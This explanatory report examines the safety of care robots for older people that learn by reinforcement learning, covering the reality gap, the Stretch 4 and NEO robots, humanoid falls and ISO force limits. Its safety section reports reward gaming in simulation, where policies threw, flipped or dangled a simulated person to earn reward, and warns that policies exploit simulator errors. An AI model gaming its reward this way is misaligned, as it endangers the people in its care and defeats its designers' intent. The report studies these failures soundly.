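# Safety of Care Robots for Older People That Learn by Reinforcement Learning

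## Care robots, reinforcement learning and why their safety is hard to show

A care robot helps people with daily activities they can no longer easily manage alone, such as eating, dressing, washing, getting out of bed or remembering to take medicine. Robots have traditionally followed movements and rules that engineers specified. Some newer ones learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that bring more reward. The reward is a number that stands in for what the designers want. Engineers have not specified what such a robot will do when, for example, a sleeve catches on an elbow, so its safety is harder to show than that of a stairlift or a hospital bed.

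### The demand for care

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, projects that people aged 65 and over will make up 26.4% of its members' population on average in 2050, up from 18.5% in 2023. The share aged 80 and over is projected to roughly double, from 4.9% to 9.6%. In the 31 countries with OECD data, there were 5 paid carers per 100 people aged 65 and over in both 2013 and 2023. This ratio understates the growing shortage of carers, because people aged 80 and over, who tend to need the most help, are the fastest-growing part of the group.

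Carers are difficult to recruit because the pay is low, contracts are insecure and the work is physically and mentally demanding. European countries have relied on migrants, whose share of the care workforce rose from 14% to 21% in the decade to 2024. The OECD's *International Migration Outlook 2026* (2026) has a special chapter on their contribution. Families do most of the work. Across 25 countries, the OECD found that about one in eight people aged 50 and over gives informal care. In 2020 the OECD projected that its members would need 13.5 million more care workers by 2040, a rise of 60%, to keep the ratio of carers to older people constant.

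The WHO's *Ageing and health* (2025) projects that the number of people aged 60 and over worldwide will reach 1.4 billion in 2030 and 2.1 billion in 2050. It also states that there is "no typical older person". Some 80-year-olds have the capacities of many 30-year-olds, while other people decline much earlier. This variation makes care robots harder to design, since a pull that one person's shoulder tolerates may injure another's.

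Robots are one proposed solution to the shortage. Gerard Canal, a roboticist at King's College London who wrote Ingenia's *The future of assistive robots*, thinks they should be only a small part of care, because people also need human company.

### Care tasks by how much the robot touches the person

A robot can remind someone to take a tablet or fetch a dropped phone without touching them, but it can still hurt a person by accident, for instance by standing where someone is about to walk or by dropping what it carries. Even this simple help is at an early stage. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes the quest for helpful, lifelike home robots as "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer.

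*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 US study in which 92% of nursing-home residents and people receiving care at home needed help with dressing. Feeding and dressing are meant to involve light contact, but even a small force can do harm in the wrong place. Canal points to the fork in a feeding robot's gripper and the razor in a shaving robot's, and notes that a robot helping with a jacket could injure someone by forcing an arm. A feeding robot also has to wait while the person is chewing or talking.

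Lifting and repositioning need heavy contact, with the robot bearing much or all of a person's weight, so a mistake can mean a fall. The case for automating these tasks is strong because they are among the most physically hazardous for care staff. In August 2026, at a competition in a Beijing retirement community, a prototype two-armed robot put its arms round a person seated on a mock care bed, lifted them and set them down on a chair. Beijing Daily's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026) gives the robot's maximum load as 90 kg and does not mention reinforcement learning.

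In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a robot for bed-to-wheelchair transfers, but tested it on a medical mannequin. The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, far less than an adult of that height, and the robot's joints limit its load to about 35 kg. The team trained the robot in simulation, then replayed the resulting movement on the real machine "open-loop", meaning without using sensor readings to correct the movement along the way.

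### Reinforcement learning with a sleeve

Hao and colleagues built a robot arm that pulls a jacket sleeve up to a seated person's shoulder. At the start, the robot is holding the jacket by the shoulder opening and the person has already put a hand into the sleeve. The robot's design shows what the standard terms mean in practice, and a later section describes the experiment.

About once a second, a depth camera supplies an *observation*, a cloud of points in space that are each labelled as garment, arm or gripper. The observation doesn't capture the full situation, which engineers call the *state*, because the sleeve covers part of the arm and may hide how the elbow has bent. The robot then carries out an *action*, which here consists of six numbers, three for how far the gripper moves and three for how it turns. After the move, the robot receives a *reward*, which rises as the sleeve travels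 further up the arm and falls if the robot presses too hard or comes too close. The *policy*, which maps each observation to an action, is a neural network that takes in the points and outputs the six numbers. Learning means adjusting the network's internal weights.

An algorithm that chased only the next second's reward would choose badly, because a quick tug now may jam the cloth later. Training therefore aims at the reward added up over the whole attempt. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write this quantity, the expected discounted return, in a form that simplifies to

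$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *s* the state and *a* the action at step *t*, R the reward and T the last step. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward after 50 steps counts for about 61% of its value. 𝔼 is the average over everything that can differ between attempts, such as how the person sits and how the cloth falls.

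To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the robot earns 1 point for each centimetre of arm it covers and loses points for each step with excessive force. Ten centimetres remain. Five gentle steps of 2 cm each give a return of about 9.8, slightly under 10 because of the discount. One hard yank covers the same distance in a single step and gives 10 minus the penalty. Training will favour the gentle steps if the penalty is 5, but it will favour the yank if the penalty is 0.1, because the yank then returns 9.9. The robot has no explicit instruction about yanking, so what it learns here depends on the size of the penalty.

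Because the expected return is an average, a rare injury barely lowers it. If an injury subtracts 100 points and happens once in 10,000 dressings, it lowers the expected return by 0.01, which a slightly faster pull would offset. A policy can therefore finish training with an excellent return and a rare, serious fault.

Training starts with more or less random movements. The algorithm runs the policy many times, compares the returns, and shifts the weights so that actions which led to higher returns become more likely. This takes far more attempts than a real person could sit through. Miller and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated copies of their scene in parallel, a rate of practice no real robot could match, and so reached competitive performance on the mannequin transfer in about an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

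### Where the learning takes place

Training usually begins in simulation, where no one can be hurt. Problems arise when the policy moves to a real robot, because the simulator differs from the world. Aljalbout and colleagues call these differences the *reality gap*; other writers call them the simulation-to-reality gap. Contact is one of the main sources of this gap. Real materials deform under pressure, stick and slip, while simulators use simplified points of contact and idealised springs. Simulated people are even less realistic, usually with preset motions and a few basic reactions. Hao and colleagues trained with still arms because the cloth in their simulator was too unstable around moving ones. They also left out force sensing because no simulator modelled it realistically for garments.

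A policy may learn to exploit such errors, because training rewards whatever raises the return, including movements that work only because the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy to a real robot can endanger anyone nearby. They measure the effect of simulator errors by the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. This gap can be small even when the simulator is imperfect, provided that the policy is robust to the differences. But a small gap doesn't show that a policy is safe, because a policy that handles people roughly can score equally well in simulation and in reality if the reward doesn't account for rough handling.

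Algorithms can also learn from recorded trials on a real robot. In offline reinforcement learning, they train on stored experience without running new trials. Hao and colleagues had their simulation-trained policy dress eight volunteers, recorded 192 attempts, and then adjusted the policy using the recordings. The adjustment put nobody at risk, but making the recordings required people to sit beside a robot running the unadjusted policy. Recordings also cannot show what would have happened if the robot had moved differently.

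A robot can also learn as it works, which avoids the simulator's errors but brings back the danger that simulation was meant to remove. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) states that, without a model of its actions' consequences, a robot cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. A person can stand by and intervene, but according to the same article, this would take a prohibitive amount of labour in complex real-world uses.

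### Two other ways to make a robot behave

An engineer could instead write the dressing behaviour by hand, with rules such as following the line of the forearm at a set speed, turning at the elbow, and stopping if the force passes a limit. Anyone can read such rules and ask what the robot would do in a given case. They work well when there are few cases, but cloth folds in too many ways, and people move too unpredictably, for rules to cover everything that can happen in a sleeve.

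Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrations. A team at the University of York built a dressing robot that learned this way from a person. The demonstration led them to use two arms, because a single arm could force the wearer to bend awkwardly. Demonstrations can also come from a simulator. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated simulated scenes of washing and scratching, trained policies to imitate the movements in them, and tested the policies on 12 participants. The robots completed about 80% of the task in reality, compared with about 90% in simulation. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) avoids that loss by training its real robot on separately collected data instead of transferring a policy from simulation. Its diffusion policy, a type of network that usually learns from recorded examples, succeeded in 89% of 252 trials with people whose arms were moving.

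One reason to use reinforcement learning despite results like these is that imitation copies the faults in its examples. Hao and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation in the adjustment stage and tested both versions in a second simulator. The sleeve covered an average of 45% of the upper arm with imitation, compared with 64% with reinforcement learning. They attributed the difference to the recordings, which included many poor attempts. Reinforcement learning can favour the better moves in mediocre recordings.

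This freedom also makes reinforcement learning hazardous, because the robot may learn behaviour that no carer would ever demonstrate. A robot that learns by imitation can also fail in many ways, but its examples at least come from people or planners who were trying to do the task properly.

### Three questions about safety

Miller and colleagues give a mild example of how a robot could hurt someone by behaving in a way that nobody expected. In simulation, they jolted the person's chest at random with forces of 300 to 500 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 to 50 kg, to imitate spasms. The policy learned a new hold, with one hand over the person's shoulder and the body drawn closer to the robot's torso. The reward had no term for this hold. It made the carry more secure, but a tighter grip may not be good for a frail chest, and a simulated person cannot report pain.

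A robot can earn reward without giving good care, which researchers call reward gaming. Miller and colleagues also trained a simpler version of their robot for comparison. It received less information about how the robot's body lay against the person's, and its reward for transport depended only on the remaining distance to the goal. Throwing the person towards the wheelchair could therefore earn reward. Of five training runs on the longer transfer, one produced a robot that carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two launched the person into the air, one flipped the person through a full turn and only one succeeded. The throwing stopped with the full method, which withholds the transport reward when the robot and person are too far apart. Milder forms of reward gaming are much harder to spot than throwing.

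The robot's learned behaviour is stored in a network's weights, not in rules that someone could read, so the obvious way to check it is to test the robot on the people it is meant to help. But those people are largely missing from the data. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that the people who most need a robot's help are the least represented in robot datasets. Part of the reason is that data are expensive to collect. RT-1, a general-purpose robot model, needed about 130,000 demonstrations gathered over 17 months. Collection is also risky, because each example of feeding or dressing requires a person within the robot's reach. Most data for the large models that turn camera images and instructions into movements come from scenes with no people in them.

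The volunteers tend to be young. Hao and colleagues used trials with people aged 21 to 29 for training and people aged 21 to 39 for the final test. The volunteers imitated arm movements from a video to simulate tremor, spasticity and shifts of posture. Most of the first group had tired arms by the end of a session, so the team limited the final test to 22 trials per person. An 85-year-old with a stiff shoulder might manage only a few trials, and a developer would need good reason to think the robot was safe before asking them to do any.

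## Two robots in homes: Stretch 4 and NEO

A robot's body limits how much harm it can do, whatever its software has learned. A small wheeled robot with a weak arm, such as Stretch 4, can bump into someone or trip them, while a two-legged robot of adult height, such as NEO, can also fall on them. Stretch 4 is a slim home robot with a telescoping gripper, made by the Californian company Hello Robot. A University of New Hampshire laboratory has placed one with a man who has dementia. NEO is a humanoid that 1X sells for general housework, not for care.

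### Stretch 4 in New Hampshire

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how the robot helps Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a car crash in 2012. At 59, he is younger than most people who need such care. Several times a day the robot leaves its charging station and rolls up to him. It asks whether he wants to exercise and, if he says yes, plays a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine, and prompts him to wash once he has gone into the bathroom.

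The robot follows a written care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall. *An Adaptive Software Framework for Dementia-care Robots* (Gu, Begum and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system from the same university that shows how such a protocol can work. That system used a different wheeled robot and a planning program. The program reads a file that lists the robot's possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes, then computes a sequence that leads to a safe state. The sequence has branches for things that cannot be known in advance, such as whether the robot will find the person.

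One of their protocols is meant to stop someone from wandering out at night. The robot first asks the person not to leave. If that fails, it plays a recording of the carer making the same request, and if that fails too, it phones the carer and an emergency contact such as the police. Carers can change the protocol by answering a questionnaire, which rewrites the file. Eight family carers tried this after watching graduate students act out the scenes.

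Gu and colleagues considered and rejected a method closer to reinforcement learning, the partially observable Markov decision process, which some earlier dementia-care software had used. This mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty also underlies much reinforcement learning. The researchers objected that the resulting policy depends heavily on estimates that are difficult and slow to learn. Carers also find such a policy hard to understand, so they cannot tell how their own choices affect what the robot does.

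The newer system uses AI to recognise people and what they are doing. In *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025), the project's technical lead, Momotaz Begum, credits this to computer vision, which usually learns from labelled examples. A recognition mistake could trigger a reminder at the wrong moment, but it could not make the robot move an arm in a new way. The university's accounts of the trial do not mention reinforcement learning. Begum also told Sanborn that "generalist AI is not ready yet" for robots that directly serve people in the community.

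Her colleague Sajay Arthanat calls the robots "fully autonomous". That description fits the reminders, since no operator steers the robot or triggers its prompts, but it is less clear that it fits fetching. A typical Stretch 4 can pick up a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. However, the photograph of a drink delivery in O'Brien's article shows an engineer operating the robot, and the tasks O'Brien lists from Brian's protocol do not include fetching.

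The pilot involved five families for about six months each. In *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026), the University of New Hampshire reports positive feedback from participants and carers. In an undergraduate thesis, *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, Downs (2026) followed two couples who had the robot for at least three months and found that the carers felt less burdened. In one protocol, when someone has stood at the microwave long enough to suggest confusion, the robot drives over and plays a video on how to use the microwave.

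These results concern usefulness more than safety. The participants also had carers to rely on, as people without a carer are not a good fit for the study, according to a summary of the project's grant, *Smart home robot to help people with Alzheimer's live safely at home*.

A robot that only gives reminders can still do harm if people rely on it too much. Brenda Marquis used to worry about leaving her husband at home for long, but now she goes out for groceries or mahjong, confident that the robot will take care of him. If it broke down while she was out, he could miss his medicine, or fall with nobody there to help. Downs lists the lack of 24-hour technical support as a limitation of the study.

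### NEO and its operators

NEO is about 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. Its motors move the limbs by pulling on tendons, and a soft polymer structure covers it from head to toe. Its maker's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), calls it the safest humanoid on earth and states that it can lift more than 68 kg and carry 25 kg. An earlier Stretch model could lift 1.5 kg, according to *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), which tested it with residents of a care facility.

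Holding up 68 kg takes about 670 newtons, compared with 15 newtons for 1.5 kg. These figures are only a rough guide to how hard either robot could press on a person. The older Stretch was too weak to do some kinds of damage, but NEO is strong enough, so its control software has to keep the force at a level safe for a frail person, which depends on the part of the body.

According to the launch statement, NEO will open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot remotely. Early demonstrations relied heavily on remote operators. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) recounts a day that Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent with NEO. The robot loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and took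 water from a fridge, all controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Vargas still judged in *Home robots can already walk* (July 2026) that NEO needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

The operators also produce training data. According to *1X Technologies*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, they demonstrate tasks through the robot's own cameras, and 1X fine-tunes its models on the recordings. This is imitation learning. 1X has since announced a "world model", a network that predicts how a scene will develop, and states that NEO can use it to generate its own actions. Many developers train humanoids to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, but 1X does not say in its launch statement how NEO learned to walk. NEO therefore provides evidence about humanoid bodies and remote operation, but only possibly about reinforcement learning.

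1X took 10,000 preorders for NEO within five days of the launch in October 2025, at $20,000 for early delivery. In April 2026, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) announced that the first robots coming off the production line would go to the company's own staff for testing at home, and repeated the promise to ship to customers in 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" in early November 2026. A month later, there was no clear public confirmation that any customer had received one.

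### Remote operation as a safeguard

A human operator can recognise that a person is frightened or a pan is hot, which a learned policy may fail to do. Computerra reports that an operator connects only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, and that a ring on the robot's head lights up during the session. 1X also lets owners close off rooms and have people blurred in the video.

These measures protect privacy more than physical safety. An operator who connects by appointment to fold laundry isn't watching when someone gets up at three in the morning to use the toilet and the robot is acting alone. Blurring could even make contact more dangerous, because it can hide a wince, which is one of the first signs that a movement hurts.

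Operators also perceive less than a person in the room would. *Situated Participatory Design* added three cameras to its remotely operated Stretch because the robot's own camera was not good enough. An operator may have little sense of how hard the robot is pressing, and the connection can fail. Stretch can stop if it loses its connection, but a walking robot has to keep its balance with its own computer, because even a short interruption could make it fall. 1X puts a powerful computer inside NEO for what it calls safety-critical functions.

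The New Hampshire design uses the carer as a backup. When reminders failed, the 2020 robot phoned the carer, who could then open a video link and drive the robot around the home. This needs far less labour than constant supervision, but it works only if the robot detects a problem and the carer answers.

### Why cutting the power does not make a humanoid safe

Many machines have an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors. This works for a lathe or a conveyor belt because it is harmless once it stops moving. A wheeled robot is also mostly harmless without power because it stays upright, although it may drop what it is holding or block a doorway.

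A two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power, its joints give way and it collapses. Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem, since a rigid figure caught in mid-step topples like a ladder. For NEO, if its centre of mass is assumed to be 0.85 m above the floor, about half its height, the energy released in a fall is

$$E = mgh = 30\ \text{kg}\times 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2\times 0.85\ \text{m}\approx 250\ \text{J}$$

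This is the energy of a 5 kg weight dropped from about 5 metres. The estimate is slightly too high, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still some centimetres above it. If NEO toppled stiffly, like a uniform pole pivoting at its feet, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. Buckling knees would make the fall slower. A full 25 kg load carried at a height of one metre would add 245 J.

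A person in the way would absorb only part of this energy, and soft covers would reduce the force by increasing the stopping distance. The average force of an impact is the energy absorbed divided by that distance. If 50 J went into someone's hip, the average force would be 5,000 newtons over 1 cm, but 1,000 newtons over 5 cm. A cover a few centimetres thick can add no more than that to the distance.

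After the robot lands, its weight of roughly 290 newtons could still pin a person too weak to push it away. As it falls, it might also pull down someone who is holding its arm for support.

The safer way for a humanoid to stop is to put down what it is carrying, step back and lower itself to the floor or a chair. That takes time, free space, and a working battery and software, but an emergency stop is meant for when something has already failed. If the robot learned to balance by reinforcement learning, its safe stop may depend on the same learned policy that has just gone wrong. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found active research on controllers that cope with hardware faults and falls, but also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

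### The case for humanoids and the case for simpler machines

The main argument for humanoids is that homes are built for human bodies. Stairs, door handles, high cupboards and washing machines suit someone of roughly adult height with two hands. A robot of that shape could in principle do many jobs in an unaltered home, while a wheeled robot cannot climb stairs. The shape also makes it easier for the robot to learn from people, since an operator's arm movements correspond closely to its own.

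Supporters can add that 1X designed NEO to reduce the danger. According to Computerra, NEO weighs about half as much as its competitors, and 1X kept the weight down to protect children and pets. If the centre of mass is at the same height, a robot that weighs half as much falls with half the energy. NEO's price may be another advantage, since Stretch 4 costs nearly $30,000, about 50% more than NEO.

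The case for simpler machines is that few of the tasks robots can now do require legs. The New Hampshire robot gives reminders, shows videos and calls for help from a wheeled base. O'Brien reports that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes and could fall and injure people with limited mobility. Aaron Edsinger, Hello Robot's chief executive, says a humanoid appearance raises expectations that the machine will struggle to meet. Begum concluded over time that a robot's look didn't matter, although older people in her focus groups compared Stretch to a coat hanger and many preferred robots that resembled pets.

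For a frail person today, there is a stronger case for Stretch 4, the simpler machine, than for NEO. NEO's benefits depend on autonomy it has yet to demonstrate, while the risk of it falling is present from the first day. A humanoid could become the better choice for someone who lives on two floors and needs things carried between them, if humanoids become reliable enough to do it.

### Injuries, near misses and complaints

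There appears to be no public record of a care robot trained by reinforcement learning injuring someone at home. Known incidents involve other machines. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and emergency workers had to free her. The vacuum was working as designed, in a home where people sleep on the floor. A video from a Chinese festival in February 2025 appears to show a humanoid made by Unitree lurching towards spectators before staff pull it back. Computerra reports that NEO lost its balance in a demonstration for the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, and mentions no injury.

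In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a US federal court. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations and says it fired him for poor performance.

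A participant in the New Hampshire trial had a milder complaint. He had asked for a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes on walks, but came to find it intrusive because he already knew what to do. The robot's prompts are programmed, so the team can change them. A robot trained with a reward for each reminder obeyed might instead learn to give reminders too often.

Few humanoids work near people at home, so one would expect a short list of injuries. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Shipments passed 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*,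 but theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth.

The New Hampshire pilot shows how little a clean record can prove at this scale. Five homes for six months each make 2.5 robot-years. Suppose that nobody was hurt, and that injuries happen at random at an average rate of λ per robot-year. The chance of seeing none is then

$$P(\text{no injuries})=e^{-2.5\lambda}$$

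This chance is still 5% when λ is 1.2, so by the usual 95% standard, an injury-free pilot would not rule out a rate of about one injury a year per robot. Ruling out a rate above one injury per 1,000 robot-years would take about 3,000 robot-years without an injury, or one robot in each of 3,000 homes for a year.

Even that calculation depends on the robot staying the same. 1X promises that NEO will gain abilities with every software update. If an update changes how the robot moves, the earlier months without injury become weaker evidence of its safety now.

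## How much force an older body can take

The best-known limits on how hard a robot may touch a person were written for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. They are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It allows accidental contact to press on a worker only up to the point where pain begins. The experiments behind it covered 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf, so they are an obvious starting point for setting a care robot's limits. However, they did not involve reinforcement learning or older people in need of care.

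### From a pain study to a standard

ISO (2025) incorporated most of the specification into the new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations. This included power and force limiting, a method that allows contact but keeps it below set limits. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the method is now a normative requirement, while the tables of limits have moved to an informative annex. A company that relies on the method must therefore limit contact, but the values in the tables are only guidance.

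The ISO standard does not cover care robots. It excludes healthcare, service robots, consumer products, aids for physically impaired people, machines that lift people, and places that the public or non-working adults can access.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, funded by DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the 100 volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 66, and 40 were metalworkers. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, researchers held the body part still with supports such as vacuum mattresses. A machine then pressed a rounded plunger, 14 mm square, against the skin and raised the force by 2 to 5 newtons per second. The volunteer pushed a button when the pressure became painful. The researchers also measured how the pressure varied across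 the face of the plunger.

Pain thresholds varied widely from person to person. At the jaw muscle, the median was 15 N, but the most sensitive tenth of volunteers felt pain by 9 N and the least sensitive tenth only above 26 N. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 N. The specification sets its pressure limits at the third quartile of the measured thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit.

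DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains that researchers derived the force limits differently, from 180 published sources, to keep any injury below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. It lists the values that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. Where the table below gives a range, the limit varies between points in the same region.

| Body region | Clamping force | Clamping pressure | Impact force | Impact pressure |
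|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 280 N | 240–340 N/cm² |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 190–220 N/cm² | 300 N | 380–440 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N | 380–600 N/cm² |

A contact has to stay within both limits. If the pressure is even across a contact area *A*, the largest force allowed is

$$F_{\text{allowed}}(A)=\min\left(p_{\max}A,\;F_{\max}\right)$$

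where *p*max is the pressure limit and *F*max the force limit. At the breastbone, with limits of 120 N/cm² and 140 N, the changeover comes at about 1.2 cm². A padded robot forearm touches a larger area than that, so the force limit applies to it. For a corner or a utensil, the pressure limit is stricter. If the tips of a fork touch 0.04 cm² of someone's cheek in total, the pressure limit allows only 4.4 N, compared with a force limit of 65 N.

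Even 4.4 N may be too much force for a fork to apply, because the Mainz plunger had rounded edges. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites laboratory work in which sharp or edged objects damaged clamped skin at levels the ISO limits permit.

The pressure limits may also be too high for blunter objects. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) repeated the Mainz test with the same type of device on 11 people. Pain began at similar forces but mostly at much lower pressures. At the jaw muscle, their method gives a limit of 30 N/cm² instead of 110. They do not believe that the Mainz pressures represent actual pain thresholds, and they point to a South Korean study with similar results. The sample was small, but if Behrens and Pliske are right, the 2016 pressure limits are too high even for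 healthy workers. The insurers state in DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that they have submitted the newer results to the standards committees for the next revision.

### Why clamping and impact have different limits

When a robot arm bumps into a person's free arm, the person's arm swings away and the force soon fades. A clamped body part cannot move away, so the robot can keep pressing on it and deforming the tissue. Thumm and colleagues divide a contact into two phases. In the first half second, the peak force matters most. The later phase is one of sustained pressure, which is negligible if the person can move away.

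ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits for impacts at twice those for clamping, except at the skull, forehead and face, where *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that the limits are the same. The factor of two came from older literature. Behrens and Pliske later tested it by swinging a weighted pendulum at volunteers, a little faster each time, until they said "stop". People tolerated more force in a brief impact than in clamping at every point tested, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a finger joint. It was 1.2 at the breastbone, where Behrens and Pliske recommend an impact limit of 110 N instead of the specification's 280 N. For the hand, they found the specification mostly too strict.

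The distinction between free impact and clamping matters because people receiving care often cannot move away. Someone in an armchair has a backrest behind them, and someone in bed has a mattress, so a push on the chest that would be a free impact for a standing worker can clamp them against it. The same can happen to a person who is too weak or too slow to move away.

DGUV advises factories to design the workplace so that robots do not touch the head and any unavoidable clamping affects only the arms and hands. It also requires that trapped workers be able to free themselves. A feeding or shaving robot has to work at the face, and its user may be unable to reach a release switch.

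### Whether the limits hold for older people

The Mainz researchers found that age had only a minor effect on pain thresholds, but none of their volunteers was older than 66. DGUV warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". Behrens and Pliske excluded anyone above working age, and their doctors rejected people with medical conditions that might cause complications.

Evidence from outside robotics on how age affects pain is mixed. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including a meta-analysis, as evidence that older people feel pain at lower pressures. *Reference intervals and sources of variation of pressure pain threshold*, a study of 158 healthy Japanese adults with an average age of 35, found that the effect of age varies by body part.

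*Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values* reports measurements from pain-free older adults, taken by pressing a 1 cm² probe against the wrist, leg, neck and back. The figures are averages over the area of the probe, so a designer cannot compare them directly with ISO's limits, which are for peak pressure, the highest at any point in the contact area. The peak can be much higher than the average. At the jaw muscle in the Mainz study, the median force of 15 N was about 8 N/cm² averaged over the plunger, but the median peak was 66 N/cm².

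If older people had a lower pain threshold, a robot within the limits would hurt them more often. It would be more dangerous if injury came before pain. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, assume that pain begins at a lower pressure than mild injury. This seems reasonable for healthy adults. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which injury began at about three times the force that caused slight pain. Old age and illness can narrow this margin by weakening tissue and dulling pain.

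Skin becomes thinner with age, and its layers hold together less firmly, so a hand that slips along a fragile forearm can tear the skin without pressing hard. Osteoporosis weakens bones, so a squeeze that a younger chest would tolerate may crack a rib. Many older people take drugs that slow blood clotting, called anticoagulants, which can turn a small bruise into a large one and make a knock on the head dangerous. In Mainz, 12,047 measurements left 10 of the 100 healthy volunteers with a total of 16 small bruises at the pelvis, thigh or calf. That is a good record for healthy people, but it offers little reassurance about someone whose blood clots slowly. Lucas and colleagues screened out people with clotting disorders.

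In each of these experiments, the volunteer ended the test with a switch or a word. Some older people can't feel pain or report it, so a robot that waits for a complaint could keep pressing. Nerve damage from diabetes can leave a foot numb, a stroke can take away feeling or speech, and a person with advanced dementia may flinch or cry out without being able to explain what is wrong.

An older person can also come to harm from a contact that neither hurts nor bruises. DGUV requires that a robot must not knock the worker over, which is a separate condition from the force limits. Suppose that someone weighs 60 kg and their centre of mass is 10 cm in front of their heels. A steady backward push at a height of 1.2 m will tip them over, unless they step back, once it exceeds

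$$F=\frac{60\ \text{kg}\times 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2\times 0.10\ \text{m}}{1.2\ \text{m}}\approx 49\ \text{N}$$

This force is about a third of the clamping limit for the chest. Most workers would take a step to keep their balance, but a frail person might fall and break a hip.

There appear to be no robot contact limits based on measurements of frail older people, partly because it is hard to justify ethically pressing on people until it hurts if they bruise easily or cannot give informed consent. Recent studies have not filled this gap. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men, and Park and colleagues tested 90 men. Lucas and colleagues tested 11 men aged 23 to 58, as a step towards a crash-test dummy that detects painful contact, and accept that such a dummy would represent only people like their volunteers.

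Developers can respond by setting their own limits well below ISO's. Hao and colleagues, for instance, had their dressing robot stop at 18 N, about an eighth of the clamping limit for the upper arm. This caution makes sense, but nobody has measured how much lower the limit should be for an 85-year-old. The limit also cannot be too low, because the robot needs enough force to pull a sleeve over an elbow.

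### Holding up a person who weighs 50 kg

Some care tasks need forces far above the collision limits. To hold up a person who weighs 50 kg, a carer or robot has to supply

$$F=mg=50\ \text{kg}\times 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2\approx 490\ \text{N}$$

The highest clamping limit in ISO/TS 15066 is 220 N, for the thighs and knees, and the limit for an impact there is twice that, 440 N. If these limits applied to all contact, they would rule out lifting anyone of this weight with a single support. But carers support people of this weight every day, usually without injuring them.

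They can do so because they spread the load. If one forearm supports the person's thighs and the other the back, each over an area of 10 by 30 cm, the average pressure is about 0.8 N/cm², less than a hundredth of the lowest pressure limit in the table. The same 490 N on the Mainz plunger would produce an average of 250 N/cm².

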